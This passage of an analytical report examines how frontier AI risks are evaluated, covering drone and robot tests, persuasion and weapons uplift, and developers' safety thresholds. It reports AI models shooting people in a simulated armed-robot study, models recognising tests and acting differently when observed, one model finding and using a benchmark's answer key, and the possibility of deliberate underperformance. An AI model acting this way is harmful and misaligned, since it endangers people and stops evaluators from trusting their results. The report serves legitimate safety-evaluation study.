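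How a test is scored also affects what it shows about risk. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* had models directly control a drone's movements. Small open models navigated well but failed to follow the required format and to end the task properly. Counting such flights as failures makes sense when evaluating a finished product. For assessing risk, a separate navigation score may be better, because a few lines of ordinary software might fix the formatting and stop the drone at the right moment.

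Other tests cover only part of the problem. *AirCopBench* (Zha, Fan and colleagues, 2026) asked 40 models questions about what several drones could see, and the best model scored about 24 per cent below people on average. This test measures perception and doesn't involve flying. *Butter-Bench* (2025), another Andon project, put models in charge of a household robot with a separate controller for its movements. The models had particular trouble planning movements in several steps, and extra training for robotics didn't help. TIME's newsletter In the Loop reported that no model scored above 40 per cent on fetching butter from another room, while people scored nearly 100. Those models date from 2025, however, and judging by the Project Fetch results, such figures go out of date quickly.

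#### Military drones

*Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later test of a much more clearly dangerous use, in which models wrote flight software for simulated attack drones and improved it over a fixed number of flights. The best model, Claude Opus 5, hit its target on 80 per cent of flights in the easiest setting and almost never in the hardest ones, averaging 20 per cent across all nine settings. That average, like the composite score in the robotics suite, depends on how many hard settings the researchers included.

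The score counts every flight, including the early ones that the model used to find mistakes. A model whose software failed on the first six of twelve flights and worked on every flight after that would score only 50 per cent. The models also had no internet access and no human partner. For these reasons, Anthropic calls the results a floor on what models can do. But the simulation was much simpler than reality, and software that works there may fail on a real drone, so the results are a floor only for simulated flight.

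#### What AI adds for a person

None of these drone tests measured uplift. Holder doubts that uplift is the main danger, because the knowledge is fairly easy to find and one drone can do only limited damage. Holder thinks a motivated person could have built such a system in 2022. A Russian-language news report, 24.KG's *Инженер из Сан-Франциско создал дрон с ИИ для преследования людей*, gives this some support. An engineer in San Francisco and a programmer friend bought a drone for $115 and within a few hours had it recognising a face and chasing the person.

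That example shows what two skilled people could do, but many more people can't program at all. Skilled people may also find AI useful. Anthropic reported that a small group of developers in Russia had used Claude to work on software for a swarm of attack drones, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). The case shows demand for this kind of help, but not how much less the group would have achieved without Claude.

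Researchers could answer much of this with a controlled trial, which would be far easier to run than one in biology. They could ask novices to make a small drone follow a volunteer, give half of them access to AI, and count how many succeed in each group. A trial with 100 people in each group, all working separately, would be much more informative than a comparison of two teams.

### Whether a model will use a robot to cause harm

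A model that can't balance a humanoid robot can still be dangerous if a competent controller handles the movement. The model's choices then matter more than its motor skills, and measuring them requires a test of propensity. The Romanian news report *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet* (2026) describes one such test, published on the forum LessWrong in November. Researchers put five models in charge of a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun, but didn't tell them to use it. They ran each model 30 times in each of three scenarios.

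When a protester blocked the robot's way into a warehouse, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs. When a man was beating a warehouse worker, Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 runs and GPT-5.6 in 13. The other three models, including Claude Opus 5.5, never fired. With 30 runs, GPT-5.6's true rate in the protester scenario could be from about 50 to 85 per cent, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between it and the models that never fired.

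It is less clear how these models would behave with a real robot. GPT-5.6 shot the worker's attacker in one of ten runs when told it was in a simulation, and in seven of ten otherwise. If models behave better when they think nothing is at stake, a simulated test could understate the danger. The scenarios were also unusual, since few companies would give a delivery robot a gun.

Models may also help a human operator choose whom to attack. In a test by the evaluation firm Vals AI, most models marked military targets in computer-generated drone images when asked to, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

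A robot may be unsafe even if its language model refuses such requests. Holder cites research suggesting that safety training doesn't carry over well when developers turn a language model into a controller that converts images and instructions into movements. The controller might obey a harmful instruction that the original model would have refused, so evaluators need to test refusals again on the finished robot.

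## Errors shared by all these evaluations

Testing refusals on the finished robot would not remove the errors that robot tests share with persuasion and weapons tests. In all three areas, the usefulness of the results depends on the tools and attempts a model gets, whether it recognises the test, which version the evaluators use and how old the model is when the results are read. These errors mostly make models look less capable or better behaved than they are, though some do the opposite.

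### Elicitation and repeated attempts

Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, as it did with the robot arm before researchers added a pointing tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its capability results a lower bound because other prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more capability.

Even small changes in settings can change how models rank. Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to suit the reasoning settings of newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 59 per cent on the old version and 55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 56 to 59, so their order reversed although neither model had changed. Anthropic doesn't think differences this small matter for weapons risk. That seems right, but it also implies that a lead of 3 or 4 points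 on a leaderboard doesn't mean much.

The number of attempts matters more. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of success each time, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{10} \approx 0.89$$

or 89 per cent. An evaluator could honestly report either figure. But the calculation works only if 20 per cent is the chance of success on a single task. If a model always solves one task in five and never solves the others, its average is also 20 per cent, and ten attempts at each task won't improve it. Evaluators have to repeat each task to tell these cases apart.

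The best run matters when the user can easily try again after a failure and can recognise success. Someone with several cheap drones can test which program flies, and a fraudster can tell that a scam worked when the money arrives. The average matters more when each attempt takes weeks or the user can't tell a good answer from a bad one. If a novice has ten laboratory protocols, two of them correct, and picks one at random, the chance of picking a correct one is 20 per cent. Anthropic's biology and chemistry exercises suggest that recognising errors is a real obstacle. People who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward.

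A safeguard has to withstand the attacker's best attempt. When OpenAI tests resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) over several attempts, a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model that resists 99 per cent of independent attempts has a 37 per cent chance of resisting 100 in a row.

Elicitation can also make a model look too capable, if the set-up gives away answers. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found and used the answer key. The effect on a published score can be small. After finding three more unintended solutions, Anthropic lowered the model's best single-agent score on that test from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. OpenAI had a similar problem with a test in which models had to find the one protein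 out of five that would bind to a target. Some interim versions of its models inferred that only one answer was right because a setting had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI is retiring the test.

Evaluators can reduce both errors by checking transcripts for shortcuts and publishing the success rate for one, ten and a hundred attempts, along with the tools and time allowed. But they can't know whether someone else will later find a better prompt.

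### When a model recognises a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Researchers look for signs that a model recognizes a test in the reasoning it writes before answering, or in its internal activity.

| Model and setting | Where researchers looked | Rate in the test | Rate in real use |
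|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra, deception and sabotage tests | Written reasoning | 41.1% (50.6% at maximum effort) | – |
| GPT-5.5, same tests | Written reasoning | 27.7% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated coding work | Written reasoning | 9.6% | 0.76% (several models) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same simulation | Written reasoning | 2.8% | 0.76% (several models) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one alignment test | Model's own words | about 9% | – |
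| Anthropic's study, programming test | Internal activity | about 26% | under 1% |
| Anthropic's study, destructive coding test | Internal activity | about 16% | under 1% |

The first four rows come from OpenAI and include results from the evaluation firm Apollo Research. The rest come from Vishwarupe and colleagues. The methods differ too much to compare Claude with GPT, but the rise from 27.7 to 41.1 per cent in Apollo's tests is a like-for-like comparison at the same reasoning effort. None of the figures comes from a test of persuasion, weapons knowledge or robot control, so they show that the problem exists but not how large it is for those capabilities.

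Recognising a test distorts the result only if the model then behaves differently. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the size of that change the evaluation differential:

$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

Here *P*ₜ is how often a behaviour occurs in test-like conditions and *P*ᴅ is how often it occurs in conditions like real use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of test runs and the limit for safe use is 10 per cent. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 5 + 20 = 25 per cent, so the model passes the test but exceeds the limit in use.

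There is experimental evidence that awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo found that a model acted covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. The effect looks smaller elsewhere. Anthropic saw "concerning hints" of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, but this awareness appeared to affect behaviour only modestly. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra had 53 per cent fewer serious misbehaviour flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57 per cent fewer after researchers excluded tasks in which either model mentioned a test. That suggests stated awareness didn't cause Astra's lower rate, but the check would miss a model that recognised the test without writing it down.

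Awareness of being tested usually makes a model look safer than it is. In the armed delivery robot scenario, GPT-5.6 shot an attacker less often when researchers told it that it was in a simulation. Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because the model may be careless when it thinks nothing is real. The UK AI Security Institute faced this problem with Astra, which attacked outside targets in simulated cybersecurity tests and often considered that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly spotted a simulation, the test overstates the danger. A model could also recognise a capability test and deliberately do badly on it.

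Making tests more realistic helps. OpenAI's simulation replayed 54,218 coding tasks that the company's employees had given to models. When a judge model had to pick out the real transcript from a pair, it chose Astra's replayed version 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A developer could do something similar with everyday conversations to measure manipulation. It would be much harder for weapons, because there should be few real conversations to copy and no safe way to let the model go on helping.

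Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit that runs the same task in test-like and realistic conditions, then narrows the claim to what the comparison supports. If a model does something in a test, the claim that it can do so still holds. A claim about how often the model does it becomes weaker, and a claim that the model stays below a safe limit may have to be withdrawn. By this reasoning, test awareness undermines results like FAR.AI's attempt rates more than it does a demonstration that a model can design DNA fragments. The audit can't be applied to some scenarios because they exist only as tests and have no realistic version for comparison.

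### With and without safeguards

Developers often have several versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic offers Fable to the public with extra safeguards in areas such as biology, and offers Mythos to vetted users with looser safeguards. It also makes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards for testing. Results from the helpful-only version show the model's capability rather than how the public product behaves, which has to be measured on Fable.

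Suppose that 4 per cent of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone and 8 per cent succeed with a model that has no safeguards. If safeguards stop nine users in ten from getting any help, the success rate with the product is

$$0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 8 = 4.4 \text{ per cent}$$

Suppose a model gives an uplift of 0.4 points with its safeguards and 4 points without them. A weak model with no safeguards could also give 0.4 points, but it would be much less dangerous. If someone published a reliable jailbreak for the safeguarded model, its uplift would rise to 4 points, while the weak model's would stay at 0.4. Testing only the version without safeguards would overstate the uplift available to users while the safeguards were working. A report needs both results to show how much depends on the safeguards.

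#### Estimating capability from a model that refuses

OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how and troubleshooting. Astra scored 63.33 per cent, below the company's threshold of 80. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. Those scores correspond to 38 and 54 questions, so whether Astra reaches the threshold depends on the 16 questions it didn't fully answer. It needed ten of them right. If it had done as well on them as on the others, it would have scored about 86 per cent.

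Counting refusals as correct is a sensible precaution when testing a single model, because it gives an upper limit on the model's score, but it is a poor way to compare models. If two models would each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but one refuses 30 questions at random, the first scores 60 per cent and the second 42. The adjustment raises the second model's score to 72 per cent, although the two are equally capable. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of Astra's scores mostly to its safety training, and *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, also says the few large gains are probably artefacts of the adjustment.

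The adjustment can change which company's model appears better at virology. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent on the updated Virology Capabilities Test. On what seem to be the same questions, Astra scored 55.8 per cent before the adjustment and 63.1 per cent after it.

Testing a helpful-only version measures capability more directly, but still imperfectly. Anthropic used an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1 for some of its biology tests, and even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Removing safeguards also doesn't always raise scores. On one of OpenAI's protein tests, ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test about how coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored higher, with 0.45 against 0.42. Both tests use harmless-looking prediction tasks, so refusals probably had little effect on the scores.

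#### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the result without safeguards is the more relevant one for deliberate misuse, because users can remove the refusals and skip the filters that a company would run on its servers. In the example above, anyone willing to do a little extra work would get the full 4 points of uplift.

Even testing without safeguards may understate what an open model can do, because users can add abilities as well as remove restrictions, as researchers did when they made open models more persuasive. A developer planning an open release should therefore also train a copy for the harmful task and test it. The developer also has to allow for tools and prompts not yet invented, since people can still use the model years later.

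### Results that arrive late

By the time researchers publish a study, developers have usually released stronger models. Which model is strongest depends on the task, so the last column of this table names one of the leading models at publication.

| Study | Models tested | Published | A leading model by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion, in *Science* | 19, including GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
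| Computer-based biology trial | Leading models of mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4 | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Laboratory biology trial | Leading models of mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4 | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| AI against expert persuaders | Several, including Claude Opus 4.6 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Nine automated persuasion tests | 15, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra |

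Results become more outdated after publication. The laboratory trial's models were roughly eight months old when its results appeared, and well over a year old by October 2026. That is long enough for models' abilities to change a lot, as the two Project Fetch experiments showed.

Old capability results will usually understate what current models can do, but a newer model isn't always much better. On a test of predicting whether variants of a virus shell will package properly, Astra scored 0.528 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529. Biology experts who had tried both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model's help as equal or lower. Old propensity results can be too high or too low for current models, because attempt rates like those FAR.AI measured can rise or fall with each round of safety training.

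Tests before release avoid this delay but may leave evaluators very little time. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning for only two. It saw low rates of misbehaviour but concluded that they were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the testing period was short and partly because Astra so often recognised the tests. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and says further laboratory studies may change that conclusion.

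Starting human tests on an unfinished model saves time but leaves some uncertainty about whether the final version behaves the same way. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, experts mostly used an earlier snapshot that the company considers representative. Anthropic also says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. That is a reasonable use of scarce staff, but if benchmarks determine which models count as frontier, Anthropic could skip the only test that would reveal that a model with poor benchmark scores helps people a great deal.

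### Why averaging doesn't remove these errors

Averaging reduces random errors because some results are too high and others too low. It does nothing about an error that pushes every result the same way. If *k* tests share a bias *b*, and each also has an independent random error of typical size *s*, the typical error of their average is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{k}}$$

If weak elicitation lowers every score by 10 points and each test also has a random error of 8 points, one test will typically be off by 12.8 points and the average of 16 tests by 10.2. The 16 scores will be fairly close together, which makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

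Agreement between evaluators can be misleading. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review on LessWrong, points out that the model's evaluators came largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

An average can also hide the most important difference, which is between how a model behaves in tests and how it behaves in realistic conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One always shows a behaviour in tests and never in realistic conditions, while the other shows it half the time in both. Both score 50 per cent when the two conditions are weighted equally. A model that behaved perfectly in every test and badly everywhere else would also score 50 per cent.

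Evaluators also cannot count on opposite errors to cancel, because they rarely know how large each one is. On a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. But the test appears to be saturated and its targets were simulated, so Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive instead of guessing at a correction.

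It makes more sense to weigh each result by the errors that could have produced it than to average the results. If a model fails to fly a drone through a building in three tests with poor tools but succeeds in a fourth with good tools, then it can do the task, unless the fourth test leaked the answer.

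## Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities they look for and what safeguards they will add if a model has them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR compared 12 of these policies and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

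### From a capability to a safeguard

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first names a capability, such as help with biological and chemical weapons, and works out how it could lead to severe harm. It then describes in words the levels at which that harm would become more likely. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards while it is still developing the model.

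OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers, using a version that almost never refuses. It decides beforehand what score on each test would suggest that the model may have reached a level. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then reviews the results. It either decides whether the model has reached the level or asks for further evaluation, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. The group also judges whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

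The group makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgement, so no single score decides the outcome. In May 2026 the company published a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements. The framework says that some tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a level, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has. Most of the written biology tests should be read this way. OpenAI has also treated models as having reached a level when it couldn't rule this out.

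Safeguards need separate tests. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe an automated system that searches for jailbreaks in the filters against biological weapons. Anthropic wanted the system to match or exceed the combined findings of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. It announced in October 2026 that it had met this goal.

OpenAI's framework is vaguer about how well safeguards have to work. The critic ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considers the 2025 version better organised than its predecessor, but objects that it generally doesn't say how confident OpenAI must be in a safeguard, and so doesn't commit the company to much. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not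 meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The same test result could therefore lead to weaker safeguards, depending on what competitors have released.

### How three developers treat the three capabilities

OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November do not include a replacement.

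The text below covers version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, which are the versions Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026. In November, Anthropic was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

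| Capability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts develop novel ones, or makes a threat without human help | CB-1: helps people with basic technical backgrounds. CB-2: helps expert-backed teams cause far more damage than COVID-19 | One level, which also covers nuclear and radiological weapons: helps people with low to medium resources |
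| Persuasion | No longer tracked since April 2025; listed without levels in the 2026 legal framework | Runs tests; threshold unconfirmed | Exploratory level for harmful manipulation |
| Robot control | No category in either framework | Threshold unconfirmed | Threshold unconfirmed |

### Biological and chemical weapons

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

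People without the model also get better tools over time, which affects most measurements of uplift. OpenAI's definition deals with this by fixing the year of comparison at 2021. In the invented trial repeated after two years, uplift fell from 4 points to 3 because the control group had improved too. If the first control group had used the tools of 2021, uplift measured against that group would have risen to 6 points (10 successes in 100 against 4), or a factor of 2.5. But nobody can recruit a 2021 control group today, so a trial that uses the current internet for comparison will tend to understate uplift as OpenAI defines it.

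A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or if, once connected to equipment, it can make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security.

Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers significant help to more capable groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, where the potential damages are "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

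OpenAI's High level and CB-1 concern similar people, but High requires only that the novice can create the threat, while CB-1 also includes deploying the weapon. A model that was very helpful in the laboratory but useless afterwards could therefore reach High without reaching CB-1. The upper levels differ more. A model that could make a known, regulated pathogen entirely by itself would reach OpenAI's Critical level, but it would not reach CB-2 unless the pathogen could do far more damage than COVID-19.

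Neither company defines how much help is "meaningful" or "significant". The 2025 laboratory trial tested roughly the people these thresholds describe, and its results ruled out a fivefold uplift but not a doubling. The definitions don't specify whether a doubling would cross either threshold, so a larger trial could measure the uplift precisely without showing whether it crossed one.

Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic considered CB-1 too loosely specified to judge with confidence whether a model had crossed it. Anthropic also said that, on a very literal reading of CB-2, "many models already" give significant help, but that this reading doesn't match the risks the policy is about. It expected to revise the wording. Version 3.2 of the policy doesn't specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It calls instead for a compelling argument that the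 model doesn't significantly increase the chance of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm. Such an argument can include evidence that no benchmark covers, but outsiders can't check it against a standard that Anthropic set before seeing the results.

OpenAI says that it prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe, and that it uses the biological tests as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. The combined rating, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about chemical threats.

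In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research categories, which it studies without setting High and Critical levels. It argues that much of the necessary information is classified and that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get. These are sensible reasons for testing less on nuclear weapons, but they apply less to radiological weapons, which don't require a nuclear explosion.

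### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, included persuasion among the risks the company tracked. A model would reach the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. No model in the experiments with human participants comes close to that. OpenAI was still tracking persuasion when it reported the MakeMePay and MakeMeSay results for GPT-4.5, but it dropped the category in April 2025.

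The new version tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path leads from the capability to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Net new | The harm was not possible in the same form, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 |
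| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it |

OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria. It doesn't go through them one by one, and its explanation is mainly about severity. The severity threshold is high. For example, a fraudster who took $10,000 from each victim would need 10 million victims to do $100 billion of damage. The effects of political persuasion on a whole country also seem to be small.

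Difficulty of measurement is a weaker reason for excluding persuasion from the frameworks, because persuasion is easier to test on people than help with weapons is. Researchers can't yet measure how changes of opinion add up to severe harm, but they have the same problem with the results of biology tests.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead rely on its Model Spec (its published description of how its models should behave), restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse, including influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and supported technical standards and state laws for showing where AI content comes from.

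These measures address real problems, but they are poor substitutes for a capability test. A rule against political campaigning doesn't show whether a new model is better at campaigning than the last one. Investigators can find accounts that run an influence operation, but they can't tell from the transcripts how many people changed their minds, because that requires a control group. Labels may not reduce persuasion much in a conversation, since Chen and colleagues found their chatbot equally persuasive whether or not it claimed to be human.

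In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that society has to deal with some aspects of persuasion, but argues that OpenAI should still track the capability because no society-wide response could cope with a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. The LessWrong copy of the post also says that the whole point of such a framework is to track risks long before they become problems.

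The critics have the stronger argument, at least about the research categories. OpenAI created these categories for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It included nuclear weapons although it can't fully study them. Persuasion would have been easier to study, and including it would have committed OpenAI to developing better tests without requiring it to delay a release.

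Persuasion has since returned as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers influence operations and election interference. The framework sets a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It defines three tiers each for cyberattacks and weapons but none for manipulation, which it calls exploratory. OpenAI says monitoring after release may suit manipulation risks better than testing before release.

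Monitoring shows what people actually do with a model, which no test can do. But OpenAI also publishes open models, and it can't monitor the conversations people have with them on their own machines.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. The new version includes human agency among its five core values and says that models should help users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI said its models don't yet fully follow it. Measuring how far they fall short would require a test of propensity, such as the DeepMind study's counts of manipulative tactics.

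### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for manipulation. As King describes it, a model would reach this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically change beliefs and behaviors" in direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The level excludes some of what people usually mean by AI manipulation, such as writing thousands of fake news articles, because that doesn't involve direct conversation.

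"Systematically" could mean that the model succeeds with most people, or that it reliably succeeds with a small share of them across many conversations. A fraudster who wins over one person in a hundred is systematic only in the second sense. The description also gives no minimum size or duration for the change, and no point of comparison.

The choice of comparison would matter a great deal. In DeepMind's own experiment, Gemini 3 Pro with instructions to manipulate got many more people to switch funds than the cards did, which looks substantial if the threshold concerns the model's effect. On public policy, it did hardly better than the version without those instructions, which is close to no effect if the threshold concerns what manipulation adds to ordinary argument. Neither result shows severe harm, because the stakes were small.

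A workable threshold would need to name a population, a kind of decision and a minimum difference from a specified control group. For example, it could be met if the model gets at least 10 more people in 100 to make a choice that leaves them worse off than an openly persuasive human would. This number is only illustrative, and any number would be partly arbitrary, but evaluators could then agree on what they were testing even if they disagreed about the evidence. The label "exploratory" is fair for now, and even a vague threshold gives DeepMind a reason to keep running the tests.

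### Robot control

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks has a category for robots or drones. The *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and its research categories don't include robotics. Robots are relevant only indirectly, because the Critical level for biology mentions a model connected to tools and equipment, which would presumably include an automated laboratory.

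It is less certain whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind has a robotics threshold. Anterola and colleagues name cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research as the three categories that the main frontier companies track. That makes a robotics threshold unlikely, but the list also omits DeepMind's manipulation level, so it evidently leaves out some risks that only one company tracks.

A robotics category would be hard to justify under OpenAI's criteria. One drone can do only limited damage, and skilled people could already build one that follows a person without needing much help. Swarms and models that let unskilled people use armed drones are better candidates for severe harm. Without a threshold, no result on a test like Drone-Bench would trigger a commitment from the developer. Anthropic, which has run or supported much of the public testing, could find that its next model reliably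 completes the whole task and still not know from the score alone what it should do.

### Words, numbers and common thresholds

The vagueness of these thresholds is useful in practice because a developer can replace a saturated benchmark without changing its policy. A threshold defined as a fixed score on that benchmark would become useless. But the developer also chooses the new test and decides what counts as passing it. OpenAI limits this freedom somewhat by setting indicative scores before it tests a model.

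Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that outsiders could audit, while leaving companies free to be stricter. For deliberate misuse, they would base it on expected harm. For one kind of attack, the calculation comes to

$$\Delta H = s\,(N_1P_1h_1 - N_0P_0h_0)$$

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that each succeeds and *h* the harm from a success. The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. The factor *s* reflects how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's service, lower for one restricted to vetted users, and possibly higher than 1 for open weights.

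In the earlier invented example, a model that raised the chance of success from 4 to 8 per cent added 20 expected deaths a year. If that figure is for public access, vetting that cut exposure by nine tenths would lower it to 2, while an open release with an *s* of 3 would raise it to 60. A limit on expected harm could therefore allow one form of release and forbid another for the same model, which a capability level can't do by itself. But the values of *s* here are invented, and those that Anterola and colleagues use for cyberattacks are their own estimates, not based on measurements.

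For cyberattacks, they turn the calculation into a simple test. A model would need stronger safeguards if it completed a particular 32-step simulated attack on a company network even once within a fixed computing budget. Anyone with access to the simulation could check the result. But like any fixed score, it could soon be saturated.

For biology, they don't propose a number, because they consider the evidence too thin. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and find that AI helps with some more than others. Language models mostly provide information, which helps with planning and with part of the work of modifying a pathogen. Specialised biological design tools help more directly with the modification, and laboratory automation could help with obtaining and preparing materials. Existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test and ProtocolQA, concentrate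 on the informational parts. Formulation and delivery have the highest potential consequences, but evaluators have no agreed way to measure how much AI helps with them.

Multiplying the chances of success at each stage also gives too low an answer if an attacker has several ways through a stage. With one route that works 10 per cent of the time, the chance of getting through is 10 per cent. With three independent routes that each work 10 per cent of the time, it is

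$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^3 \approx 0.27$$

or 27 per cent. A test that shows a model failing on one route therefore says little about the stage as a whole.

Anterola and colleagues find that the developers' lower biological thresholds are similar enough to make a common one feasible in principle. However, only the wording is similar, and they expect the upper thresholds to be harder to align. DeepMind has published no equivalent of CB-2 or Critical, and OpenAI's published evaluations don't show how it would measure Critical.

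In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead propose shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Altman and Brockman suggest comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations (reported in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

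Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, may be useful for tracking general progress, but it would be a poor warning sign for persuasion, weapons uplift or robot control. Differences in later training were enough to make one version of GPT-4o more persuasive than another, and a simple pointing tool made Mythos Preview much better at controlling a robot arm. A common threshold based mainly on perplexity could miss both kinds of change, so developers would have to rely mostly on the other evaluations.

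## How results have entered release decisions

Developers define most thresholds in words, so it is often unclear from test results whether a model has reached one. A developer must then choose between the risk of restricting a harmless model and the risk of releasing a dangerous one without protection. With biological weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly chosen to risk restricting a harmless model.

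### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out dangerous uplift. It had measured how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, asked experts to question the model, and run automated tests of virology and DNA screening. The safeguards include filters against dangerous exchanges and tighter security for the model's weights.

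In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's executives expected upcoming models to reach the High level soon. A month later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High. The company did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

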